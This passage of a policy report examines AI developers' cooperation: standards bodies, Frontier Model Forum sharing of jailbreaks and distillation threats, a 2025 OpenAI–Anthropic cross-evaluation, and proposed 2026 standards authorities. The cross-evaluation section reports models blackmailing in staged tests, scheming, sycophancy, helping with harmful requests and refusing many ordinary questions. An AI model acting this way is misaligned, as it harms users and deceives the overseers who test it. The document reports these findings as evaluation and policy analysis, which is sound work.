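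*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) develops this argument more fully and tests it on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. In the paper's model, some delay is useful because designs improve over time, but delay becomes excessive when participants have a private interest in winning and can't easily compensate each other.

The IETF was a good place to test this because its membership changed as the internet became a big business, and because it keeps detailed public records. In the early 1990s it was a small community of mostly academic and government researchers. About half its participants came from the private sector in 1993, and more than 80% did by 2001. Simcoe used the records to collect 3,521 proposals submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. His main sample contains the 2,601 that were revised at least once.

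For each working group, he calculated the share of email addresses on its mailing list that belonged to commercial or network organisations, which he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then measured how long each proposal took from its first version to its last. Proposals that became standards took 774 days on average.

Commercial groups might be slower for reasons other than rivalry, such as working on harder problems. To separate these causes, Simcoe compared standards with other documents the IETF publishes, such as advice and experimental ideas. These go through the same process, often in the same group, but companies have much less reason to fight over them because nobody has to follow them. If greater company participation slows both kinds of document equally, the cause is probably something like technical difficulty. Simcoe attributed only the extra slowdown in standards to commercial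 conflict.

Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added an estimated 7.8 days to the time needed for a standard. Private-sector participation grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies an added delay of nearly eight months. The effect was larger for standards closer to the applications that people use, where the technology was changing faster. Proposals by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, possibly because these authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

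This is fairly strong evidence that commercial interests slowed the IETF, but it depends on the comparison documents being free of commercial conflict. Authors can also turn a disputed standard into a non-standard during the process. Simcoe tried to correct for this by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in each proposal's first version, since they suggest that its authors meant it as a standard. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012), the published version, also links the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain. Neither version shows that the standards got worse, and some of the extra time may have improved them.

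For AI safety, the commercial stakes could be larger than anything in Simcoe's data. A safety threshold could keep a company's best model off the market, whereas a rule about formatting internet messages may require some redesign work. Developers would also struggle to compensate each other, because changing a few words in the standard won't make up for having to hold back a model that would have earned billions.

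### How groups get their texts into formal bodies

Companies with similar interests can save time by settling their differences before the formal process starts. ISO/IEC's rules then give them several ways to use what they have agreed. For example, a company with offices in different countries can take part in more than one national committee, so its experts may help write the draft and then advise different countries on how to vote.

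An outside organisation can also ask a committee for "liaison" status, which requires a two-thirds vote. A category A liaison must be a non-profit with an international membership and a process for reaching consensus. It can't vote, but it can propose new standards and appoint experts, who may lead projects. Category C has looser conditions and lets an industry consortium join a single working group, though not lead it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, could apply for either category if it met the conditions.

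A consortium's finished text can be approved even faster as a Publicly Available Specification, a temporary document for urgent needs. The committee's chair can put an outside organisation's text straight to an eight-week vote, which needs only a simple majority of participating countries. If all 45 members of the AI committee voted, 23 would be enough, whereas a full standard would need 34 if no other countries voted. The specification lasts at most six years, after which the committee must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. The Commission's proposed reforms would also let EU bodies use outside specifications more widely under certain conditions.

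Borrowing a finished text can be sensible, because people who have already built something usually know where the problems are. But by then its authors and their customers may have invested so much in it that they resist large changes.

The dispute over Office Open XML, a Microsoft file format for office documents, shows how hard a company may lobby for its own format. The industry consortium Ecma International submitted it through a fast-track procedure, and national bodies voted on it in 2007. In that vote, 53% of the votes from participating countries were in favour and 26% of all votes were against, so the format missed both thresholds for approval. After revisions and a lot of lobbying on both sides, it passed in 2008 with 75% of participating countries' votes in favour and 14% of all votes against. Microsoft admitted that an employee in Sweden had offered business partners incentives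 to support the format, and the Swedish standards body threw out its own vote. The voting rules forced Microsoft and Ecma to make changes, but they didn't prevent the lobbying.

In *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008), Aija Leiponen studied the Third Generation Partnership Project, which wrote the technical specifications for 3G phones. She compared companies' membership of outside consortia and alliances with their contributions to the official committees. Companies with better outside connections tended to have more influence in the committees. Simcoe describes this as a correlation between a company's position in a network of alliances and the success of its proposals.

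In *Innovating Standards through Informal Consortia* (2014), Delcamp and Leiponen looked at patents on technology needed for the 3G standard. Companies that belonged to the same consortium were more likely to cite each other's patents, which suggests they were building on each other's research. A consortium could therefore help its members by letting them bring compatible inventions to the formal committee, but the citations don't show whether members won votes there.

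It is hard to tell how much of the members' success comes from the consortia. Suppose a company with a large research department gets 40% of its proposals accepted and a small one gets 10%, whether or not they belong to a consortium. If large companies submit 80% of the members' proposals but only 20% of the non-members', members will have a success rate of 34% and non-members 16%, even though joining the consortium made no difference.

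The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a consortium may invite companies that are already influential. Following the same companies over time helps separate the effect of membership from lasting differences between them, such as size, but not from changes that happen at the same time, such as a company hiring 50 more engineers in the year it joins several consortia. Measuring the effect properly would require companies that joined for reasons unrelated to their ability or plans, and such cases are difficult to find.

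A causal link is still plausible. Suppose ten companies meet monthly and agree on a draft, while everyone else first sees it at the formal committee. The ten have had months to fix its problems and prepare answers to objections, which gives them an advantage even if they follow every rule.

### Shared standards for AI agents

Frontier developers have already used a consortium for one kind of AI standard. The Information reported, citing a person involved in the project, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others planned a foundation to develop open-source standards for AI agents. An agent carries out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar or a company's sales records, so its developer and the makers of that software need to agree on how to connect them.

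The Agentic AI Foundation launched in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. The payments company Block contributed an agent called goose.

Under the arrangements at launch, the member companies' governing board decides on budgets, membership and new projects. Each project's maintainers, who approve changes to its text and code, make the technical decisions. The foundation is therefore a consortium in which countries have no votes. In some ways it is more open than ISO, since anyone can read the protocols for free, suggest changes, or copy them and start a rival version. But a person who dislikes the board's choices has no national body to complain to, and the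 companies that pay the most have the best chance of a board seat.

Informal coordination has had a clear advantage in speed. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in November 2024, and a year later its main competitors supported it. An ISO/IEC project that started at the same time could still have been at the working draft stage.

The consortium's work could later become a formal standard. The Linux Foundation has done this before with SPDX, a format for listing the components of software. Its affiliate, the Joint Development Foundation, submitted SPDX to ISO/IEC, and it became an international standard in 2021. If an agent protocol followed the same route, national bodies would vote on a text that developers had already implemented in many products.

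The protocol's rules could affect safety even if its main purpose is to make software work together. It might require an agent to get a person's approval before spending money, or let each company decide whether to require approval. It might also make records of the agent's actions mandatory or optional. An ISO/IEC committee could ask for a stricter rule years later, but by then thousands of products might depend on the looser one.

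The developers quickly agreed on a connection protocol for agents, but that is a poor guide to how they would do with the standards authority for frontier AI that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed in 2026. Developers will largely follow a popular connection protocol without being made to, which isn't true of a safety threshold.

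## Confidential information sharing and joint testing among AI developers

Companies find it harder to share a warning about an attack than a connection protocol, because the warning may embarrass the sender and help a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum has nevertheless run a formal channel for such warnings among six developers since March 2025. A few months later, two of the six tested each other's models.

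### What the Frontier Model Forum is

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dates in the Forum's *Publications*. Its three mandates are to identify good safety practices and support standards, to advance research, and to help companies share information with each other, governments, academics and civil society. The Forum concentrates on large dangers to public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced hacking.

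Members' fees fund this work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for fiscal year 2025. If the six members had split the 2025 amount equally, each would have paid $500,000, which is very little for companies of their size. Each member also has one seat on the board. Four of the six directors have job titles in policy or global affairs, so most of the board probably can't delay a model on their own authority.

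Like the nuclear operators' institute, INPO, the Forum doesn't lobby, though it answers government requests for comment. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the Forum's founders and several philanthropists set up in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grantee, SecureBio, wrote a 322-question test of whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Companies and regulators can now use the test.

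### The 2025 agreement, step by step

The Forum reached an information-sharing agreement 20 months after its founding. Experts and lawyers from the member companies spent about a year of that time settling what the agreement should cover and how to protect the companies legally. Meanwhile, the Forum tried simpler exchanges. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

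All six members signed the agreement, as the Forum announced on 28 March 2025 in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including who may be behind them and what signs they leave.
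- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Only members may receive the information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems. If Alder, one of the imaginary developers from earlier, told Birch about a jailbreak, Birch could use the information to fix its own model but not to tell customers that Alder's model is easier to break.

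The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum's public descriptions mention no duty to report a particular discovery, no deadline and no penalty for withholding one. A company could therefore apparently say nothing if it learned that its unreleased model could help design a dangerous virus.

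### What members say they shared

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that during the agreement's first year members had "successfully shared" the information it covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology or hacking prompts that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

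None of the three examples clearly involves a capability of concern. Members may have shared information about such capabilities too, since the Forum's general statement covers all three categories. But sharing in this category could hurt a company the most, because telling a rival what an unreleased model can do also shows the rival how far behind it is.

In February, the Frontier Model Forum said that the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety. In May, it made the stronger claim that the information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Both statements may be true, but the Forum didn't describe a specific improvement in either document.

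Outsiders can't check these claims because neither the full agreement nor the shared material is public. They don't know how many warnings members sent, whether all six contributed, or how long a company waited before telling the others.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which involve different people and duties. People often use "information sharing" more loosely, for any message about an AI danger.

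Suppose Alder, an AI developer, finds a jailbreak before anyone has used it to do harm. Warning Birch, another developer, is information sharing. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak to attack a hospital, Alder may have to notify a government authority, often within a fixed period, which is incident reporting. Closing the criminal's account, changing the safeguards and helping the hospital recover are incident response, which Alder could do badly even if it reported the attack on time.

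The March 2025 agreement provides only for information sharing. It doesn't require companies to report accidents to the government, and it doesn't create a joint team to respond to them. Sharing information about past attacks can still help companies prepare for new ones, and "incident response" is one of the nine permitted uses.

The Forum argues that voluntary sharing is better suited to near misses and early warning signs, while legal reporting duties should apply to precisely defined events. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. This is a real problem, but companies would benefit from narrow reporting duties even if broader ones made the public safer. A law could avoid discouraging sharing by basing the duty on what happened, whether or not the company had told its competitors.

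### Cooperation against distillation

The best-known use of the channel concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies often distill their own larger models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial" for distillation by malicious actors, who often get the outputs covertly or break the original developer's terms of use.

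OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publicly raised the problem of model copying in February 2026. On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. It called this collaboration between rivals rare.

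The safety argument is that a copy can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases it openly, the original developer cannot block anyone from using it. Testifying to a US House subcommittee as the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026) argued in *The AI Security Landscape* that efforts to protect American infrastructure from AI-assisted hacking would fail without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation.

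Companies also stand to make money from stopping unauthorised copying, which US officials have estimated costs American AI companies billions of dollars in lost profits each year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). The Forum's brief makes only the safety argument. This matters because members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, so a purely commercial complaint about cheap copies would be hard to fit within the agreement.

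Sharing information should help developers detect attempts to copy their models. Many of the techniques look like ordinary use, such as asking a model to grade answers or produce training examples. One company may see nothing suspicious in a few thousand requests, but might recognise the pattern if another company has described the same customer or method.

Sharing confidential information could hurt legitimate customers. The agreement lets Forum members exchange information about potential threat actors. If members shared the names of people suspected of copying their models, a researcher whom one company wrongly suspected could lose access to several companies' models at once. The Forum's public documents don't describe a way for such a person to learn of the suspicion or appeal.

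*AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS, argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient and that the government should respond too. Export controls on chips could help, because large-scale distillation still takes a lot of computing power. Meserole also asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export law, especially about distillation, so legal uncertainty may still be discouraging them from sharing.

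### When it pays to warn a rival

Suppose Alder and Birch each discover something useful to the other in every period. Sending a warning costs the sender c, in staff time, embarrassment or lost advantage, and receiving one is worth b. The sender also gains g if protecting its rival protects its own business. If both always share, each earns b + g − c. A company that stays quiet earns b once, and the other then stops sending warnings. As in the earlier cartel calculation, sharing lasts if the companies' discount factor δ is high enough:

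δ ≥ (c − g) / b.

The numbers in the table are made up, but they show how much the subject matters.

| Information | Cost to sender (c) | Value to recipient (b) | Sender's own gain (g) | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on both companies' models | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Signs that a third company is copying models | 1 | 3 | 2 | None: sharing always pays |
| A dangerous ability in an unreleased model | 4 | 3 | 0 | No value is high enough |

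Copying has a high g because a cheap copy of Birch's model competes with Alder's too. Alder gains 1 unit by warning Birch even if Birch never warns Alder in return, so the companies don't need to trust each other or penalise each other for withholding warnings. With the unreleased model, by contrast, the sender loses more from each warning than the recipient gains, although the public might benefit greatly from the exchange.

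Sharing jailbreaks is harder to sustain than the 0.33 figure implies, because the formula assumes that Birch notices when Alder stays quiet. Cartel members can see when one of them cuts prices, but Birch can't tell whether Alder hid a discovery or found nothing. Fear of a shared disaster could help. If an attack on Birch's model would make the public distrust Alder too, as an accident at one reactor made the public distrust other nuclear operators, then g is above zero and Alder has its own reason to warn Birch.

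The cooperation on distillation shows that the channel can work when members want to use it. That cooperation is weak evidence that they would warn each other about a dangerous new ability before release, and even weaker evidence that they would accept a pacing agreement.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models. They shared the results with each other to avoid misunderstandings, then published them on 27 August. The models were already on sale, and both companies accessed them through public APIs. Each company also relaxed some of the external filters on its own models that would have blocked the tests, so the results describe the models themselves more than the products people used.

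*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. In the largest part, a version of Claude played users in invented situations to try to draw out bad behaviour. Another copy of Claude scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones, usually without information about which model it was judging.

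OpenAI (2025) tested whether the two Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, avoided false statements, and refrained from scheming (deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden goal).

| Tester | Behaviour | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
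| Anthropic | Excessive agreement with users | A problem to some degree in every model except o3 |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in a staged scenario | o3 in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified version of the test |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores for both Claude models and o3 |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Avoiding false statements | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but gave more false answers |
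| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Anthropic found none of the models "egregiously misaligned", and judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models. This ranking depended partly on the test. When Anthropic let a different automated auditor choose how to test the models, with 50 runs per model, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models.

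Neither company claimed to have made a precise comparison. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also had to leave out OpenAI's o3-pro, which didn't work with the software, and any test that needed access to a model's private reasoning. A company's tests can also favor the other company's models if they target weaknesses in its own. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions replayed conversations that people had written to defeat OpenAI's models, so the Claude models' good results on those tests were partly to be expected.

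Anthropic and OpenAI both say they learned from the exercise. Anthropic gained new evidence about its models' weaknesses and improved its testing tools. OpenAI says the findings largely confirmed what it was already working on, and it had already seen the strength of its reasoning models in its own tests. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out and reported improvements in several of the areas tested, but neither company says the other's findings led to a specific change in a model. The exercise could not have delayed a dangerous release, because customers already had the models.

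No second round seems to have been published. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated tests to remain a "small part" of Anthropic's safety evaluations because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use could reach more developers. OpenAI suggested that common testing software would make future rounds easier, and saw a particular role in this for independent evaluators such as the British and American government institutes.

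### The record on five criteria

| Criterion | 2025 sharing agreement | Distillation sharing | 2025 cross-tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 months from the Forum's founding | In the press six weeks after the Forum's brief; start date unknown | Under three months from first tests to publication |
| Depth | Apparently low, since each company chooses what to send | Low, since it suits each company anyway | Modest: relaxed filters and published criticism |
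| Coverage | Six American companies | Three of the six | Two of the six |
| Compliance | Outsiders can't check | Outsiders can't check | Both companies tested and published |
| Accountability | Public summary, but no public text or shared material | Known mostly through unnamed sources | Detailed reports from both sides |

The long negotiation over the 2025 agreement may have saved time later, because the three companies already had a channel when they wanted to act against copying. The agreement still covers few developers. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. xAI and all the Chinese developers were outside the agreement, so a jailbreak that also affected their models could keep working on them after all six members had fixed it.

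### Influence on practice and evidence of outcomes

The Forum's guidance included five technical reports and 18 shorter briefs by the end of July 2026. The Forum says it played "a key role" in pioneering the frameworks that developers use to manage severe risks, but Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, more than a year before the Forum's first brief on the subject. The Forum may have more influence on the standards work that followed. It contributes to that work, and Meserole points to a project at INCITS, an American information technology standards committee, to write a standard for managing risks from frontier AI. It's unclear from this how much of the project's text comes from the Forum.

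A more recent example is the Frontier Model Forum's method for rating jailbreaks that could help with hacking. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. They combine the scores so that companies can fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. The Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to check whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly, which is necessary for the method to be useful.

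A dispute in June 2026 showed why companies might want such a method. Anthropic's Fable model went offline after Amazon supposedly found a jailbreak in it. A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* noted that the public still didn't know whether the flaw was severe or even a jailbreak, or what had motivated the Trump administration's actions. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the 2025 agreement, but no public evidence shows whether Amazon used the Forum's channel to warn Anthropic.

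The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025*, which summarises its own ratings of AI companies, found that their safety practices still fell short of emerging global standards and varied in depth and quality. This shows that members can take part in the Forum's work while leaving large gaps in their own safety practices. It doesn't show that the Forum failed, since those practices might have been worse without it.

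The effect of the shared warnings is just as hard to judge. If Birch would have found and fixed a jailbreak after 30 days, and Alder's warning lets it do so after five, the warning removes 25 days of danger. If Birch already knew about the jailbreak, the warning changes nothing, although the Forum could still truthfully count it as information shared. The Forum could publish how many warnings members sent, how many were new to the recipients, and how long the fixes took, without revealing the jailbreaks themselves.

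## The 2026 talks on slowing development and founding a joint standards authority

The Frontier Model Forum helps its members exchange warnings, but it can't hold back a model's release. In 2026 the leading developers discussed creating a joint body with rules for testing models before release, and slowing development together. At the start of December, both were still proposals as far as anyone outside the companies could confirm.

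### From Hassabis's proposal to the September talks

In July, while he still ran Google's AI work, Demis Hassabis published a proposal for a US testing body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that the industry would probably have to provide most of the money because the tests would need top engineers and a lot of computing power. The same month, AI company employees issued a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

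Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists the essay's three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would match this commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis also supported the call.

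The replies were friendly but fell well short of a pacing agreement. Altman's specific promise was about evaluators, and either company can keep such a promise whatever the other does. Agreeing that the industry should slow down does not settle how long a slowdown would last, which models it would affect or how competitors would check on each other. The public exchange may still have been useful, because a developer in an assurance game needs some reason to expect caution from its rivals, and a matched promise gives it more reason than silence would.

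The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were privately discussing a joint body before the essay appeared. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal.

Most of what outsiders know about the plan comes from a second report by The Information, published on 24 September and summarized in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). According to the report, the companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and their working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. Stan notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified the report.

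| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July | Hassabis proposes a testing body | His own published words |
| Before 12 September | The three companies discuss a standards body | Unnamed sources |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Altman and Musk reply | Public statements |
| 15 September | OpenAI says it is working with Anthropic and Google | OpenAI, on the record |
| 24 September | Name, launch date and lack of government oversight reported | Unnamed sources |
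| October | A news aggregator reports a formal launch | No known confirmation from the companies |

The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so the fact that no launch had been confirmed by early December doesn't mean the plan is late or abandoned. It is best treated as a serious plan whose details could still change.

### How FINRA works

FINRA gets its powers from Congress. The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees financial markets, and regulate their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered the following year. In 2007 it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory staff to form FINRA, a private non-profit company funded by the industry.

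A firm that trades shares for the public generally has to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most or all of its business. More than 3,000 firms belong, and their brokers must pass exams before they can sell anything.

The SEC oversees FINRA closely. When FINRA wants to change a rule, it files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Minor changes can take effect at once, but the SEC has to approve most important ones and by law must decide within 240 days. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can punish it for failing to enforce its own rules. Members from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it on FINRA's board.

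If FINRA's examiners find a serious problem, its enforcement staff can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine FINRA had ever imposed, for misleading customers and for outages that locked them out of their accounts. It also ordered Robinhood to repay customers about $12.6 million.

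Government oversight has mattered in practice. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. The National Association of Securities Dealers was supposed to police these dealers, who were also its members. In 1996, the SEC concluded that the association had failed to do so and censured it.

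American courts may also insist on such oversight. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought FINRA, a private body, was probably using government power without enough supervision. The same problem could arise if Congress required AI developers to obey the Authority, which would then probably need a government agency to oversee it.

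### How the reported plan compares

In Stan's account, which draws on follow-up reports, the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

| Feature | FINRA | The reported Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | None reported |
| Government oversight | The SEC approves most major rules and hears appeals | None, according to The Information |
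| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Three founding companies; terms for others unsettled |
| Main work | Licensing, inspections and rules of conduct | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors; unclear who would run the tests |
| Money | Industry fees and fines | Unsettled; Hassabis suggested mostly industry money |
| Punishment | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Unsettled |
| Appeals | An internal council, the SEC, then the courts | Unsettled |

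Judging by the table, the proposed authority would have little in common with FINRA. It would also be an industry body, but the companies have not so far reported adopting any of the features that force brokers to take FINRA seriously.

Compulsory membership matters most because it allows large fines. In the original example of Alder and Birch, each company gains 2 units by shipping early, whatever the other does. If a standards body catches early shipping half the time, the fine has to exceed 4 units to make waiting the better choice. A broker has to pay or leave the business, but a member of a voluntary body can resign instead. If membership is worth 3 units to Alder, it will quit rather than pay a fine of 4. Its expected loss from shipping early is then at most 1.5 units, which is less than the 2 it gains, so it still ships early.

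A voluntary body could get around this by making membership more valuable. For example, if insurers charged non-members much more, or large customers refused to buy from them, resigning could cost more than the fine. American nuclear operators have such an arrangement, since their shared insurer requires them to belong to INPO.

The number of members also affects the body's independence. If 3,000 firms shared a $300 million budget equally, each would pay $100,000, and expelling one would barely reduce the body's income. If three developers shared it, each would pay $100 million, and punishing one could cost the body a third of its income. The Authority's first chief executive might therefore be unable to offend Google, whereas FINRA can offend almost any of its members.

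FINRA's methods would also be hard to apply to AI. Its examiners mostly check whether a broker has followed rules about honesty, record-keeping and customers' money, and they don't test every share or fund that a broker sells. A body that judged whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be closer to a drug regulator. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it said that tests of dangerous abilities often give unclear answers, and such a body would face the same difficulty.

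### Why the version with federal oversight stalled

According to Stan's summary of The Information's report, the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight rather than self-regulation alone, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The account relies on unnamed sources and doesn't identify the officials who objected or their reasons.

President Trump's public comments make the outcome unsurprising. On the day OpenAI confirmed the talks, The Straits Times reported that he had dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes". Five days after the plan for an unsupervised body became public, he praised the same companies for "tremendous self-policing".

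The order might not have achieved much by itself. A president can tell federal agencies to work with a standards body or to buy AI only from its members. But FINRA can bar a firm from the market because Congress gave it a legal role, and an executive order probably couldn't give the Authority equivalent power over private developers. Without the order, the plan may have lost some legitimacy and some pressure from government buyers to join, more than any power to punish developers.

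Going ahead without the government also has risks. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of the most advanced models, and Altman told the UN Security Council the next day that he wanted national and international standards. An American industry body could write a first draft of those standards, but governments that had no part in it would have little reason to accept it unchanged.

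### Nvidia, Meta and the open-model developers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the alarm behind the talks more than the standards body itself. He called predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible" and said they were not grounded in science. At a meeting with King Charles III in September, he argued that each company should be responsible for releasing its products safely and that a coordinated pause was the wrong approach, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Days later he told the journalist Ezra Klein that "we have to shut the labs down" if they couldn't make their models safe.

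These two positions are compatible. Huang apparently thinks a company should either make a safe product or stop, and that rivals don't need to negotiate over speed. His view leaves out the case that worries Amodei, in which a careful company stops while a careless one continues. Nvidia also sells chips to nearly all of the developers, so a slowdown could hurt its sales.

Meta isn't among the three companies named in the reports about the Authority. It joined the White House accord but stayed out of an international declaration in November, so it seems more willing to make promises to the US government than to a wider group.

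Cohere's Aidan Gomez made his "cartel" accusation on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, though he accepted that AI needs guardrails. Two months later, Cohere signed the international declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open-weight models, also signed. Smaller and more open companies may therefore be willing to accept common rules if they are included from the start.

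### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that each company agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place and hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work. A board committee at each company would then evaluate the auditor's reports. According to the text, it may "make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

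WSVN also notes that some companies had already taken or promised some of these measures, so the accord required little change from them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger. The earlier numerical example partly supports him, because higher liability made delay the better choice whatever the rival did. The accord does not change what a company earns by releasing early.

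On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted deadlines. By 31 December, they would each set up an internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). They committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA reports only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

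These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. Anyone will be able to see on 1 January whether a company has announced its roadmap. The quality of the work will be harder to judge, because the auditors' reports go to the company's own board and two companies could meet "minimum internal standards" with very different rules. The Standards Authority could write a common minimum if it existed.

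Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but it contains no fines. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face legal action under ordinary American law on deceptive business practices, but one that openly missed the deadline would mainly risk bad publicity and the president's anger. His anger could matter to companies that depend on the government for contracts, permits and export licences, but it is an unreliable safeguard because his priorities can change from month to month.

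### The Paris call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty people, some by video, to discuss AI safety. They included national leaders, the US Treasury secretary, researchers and executives from seven companies. The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security.

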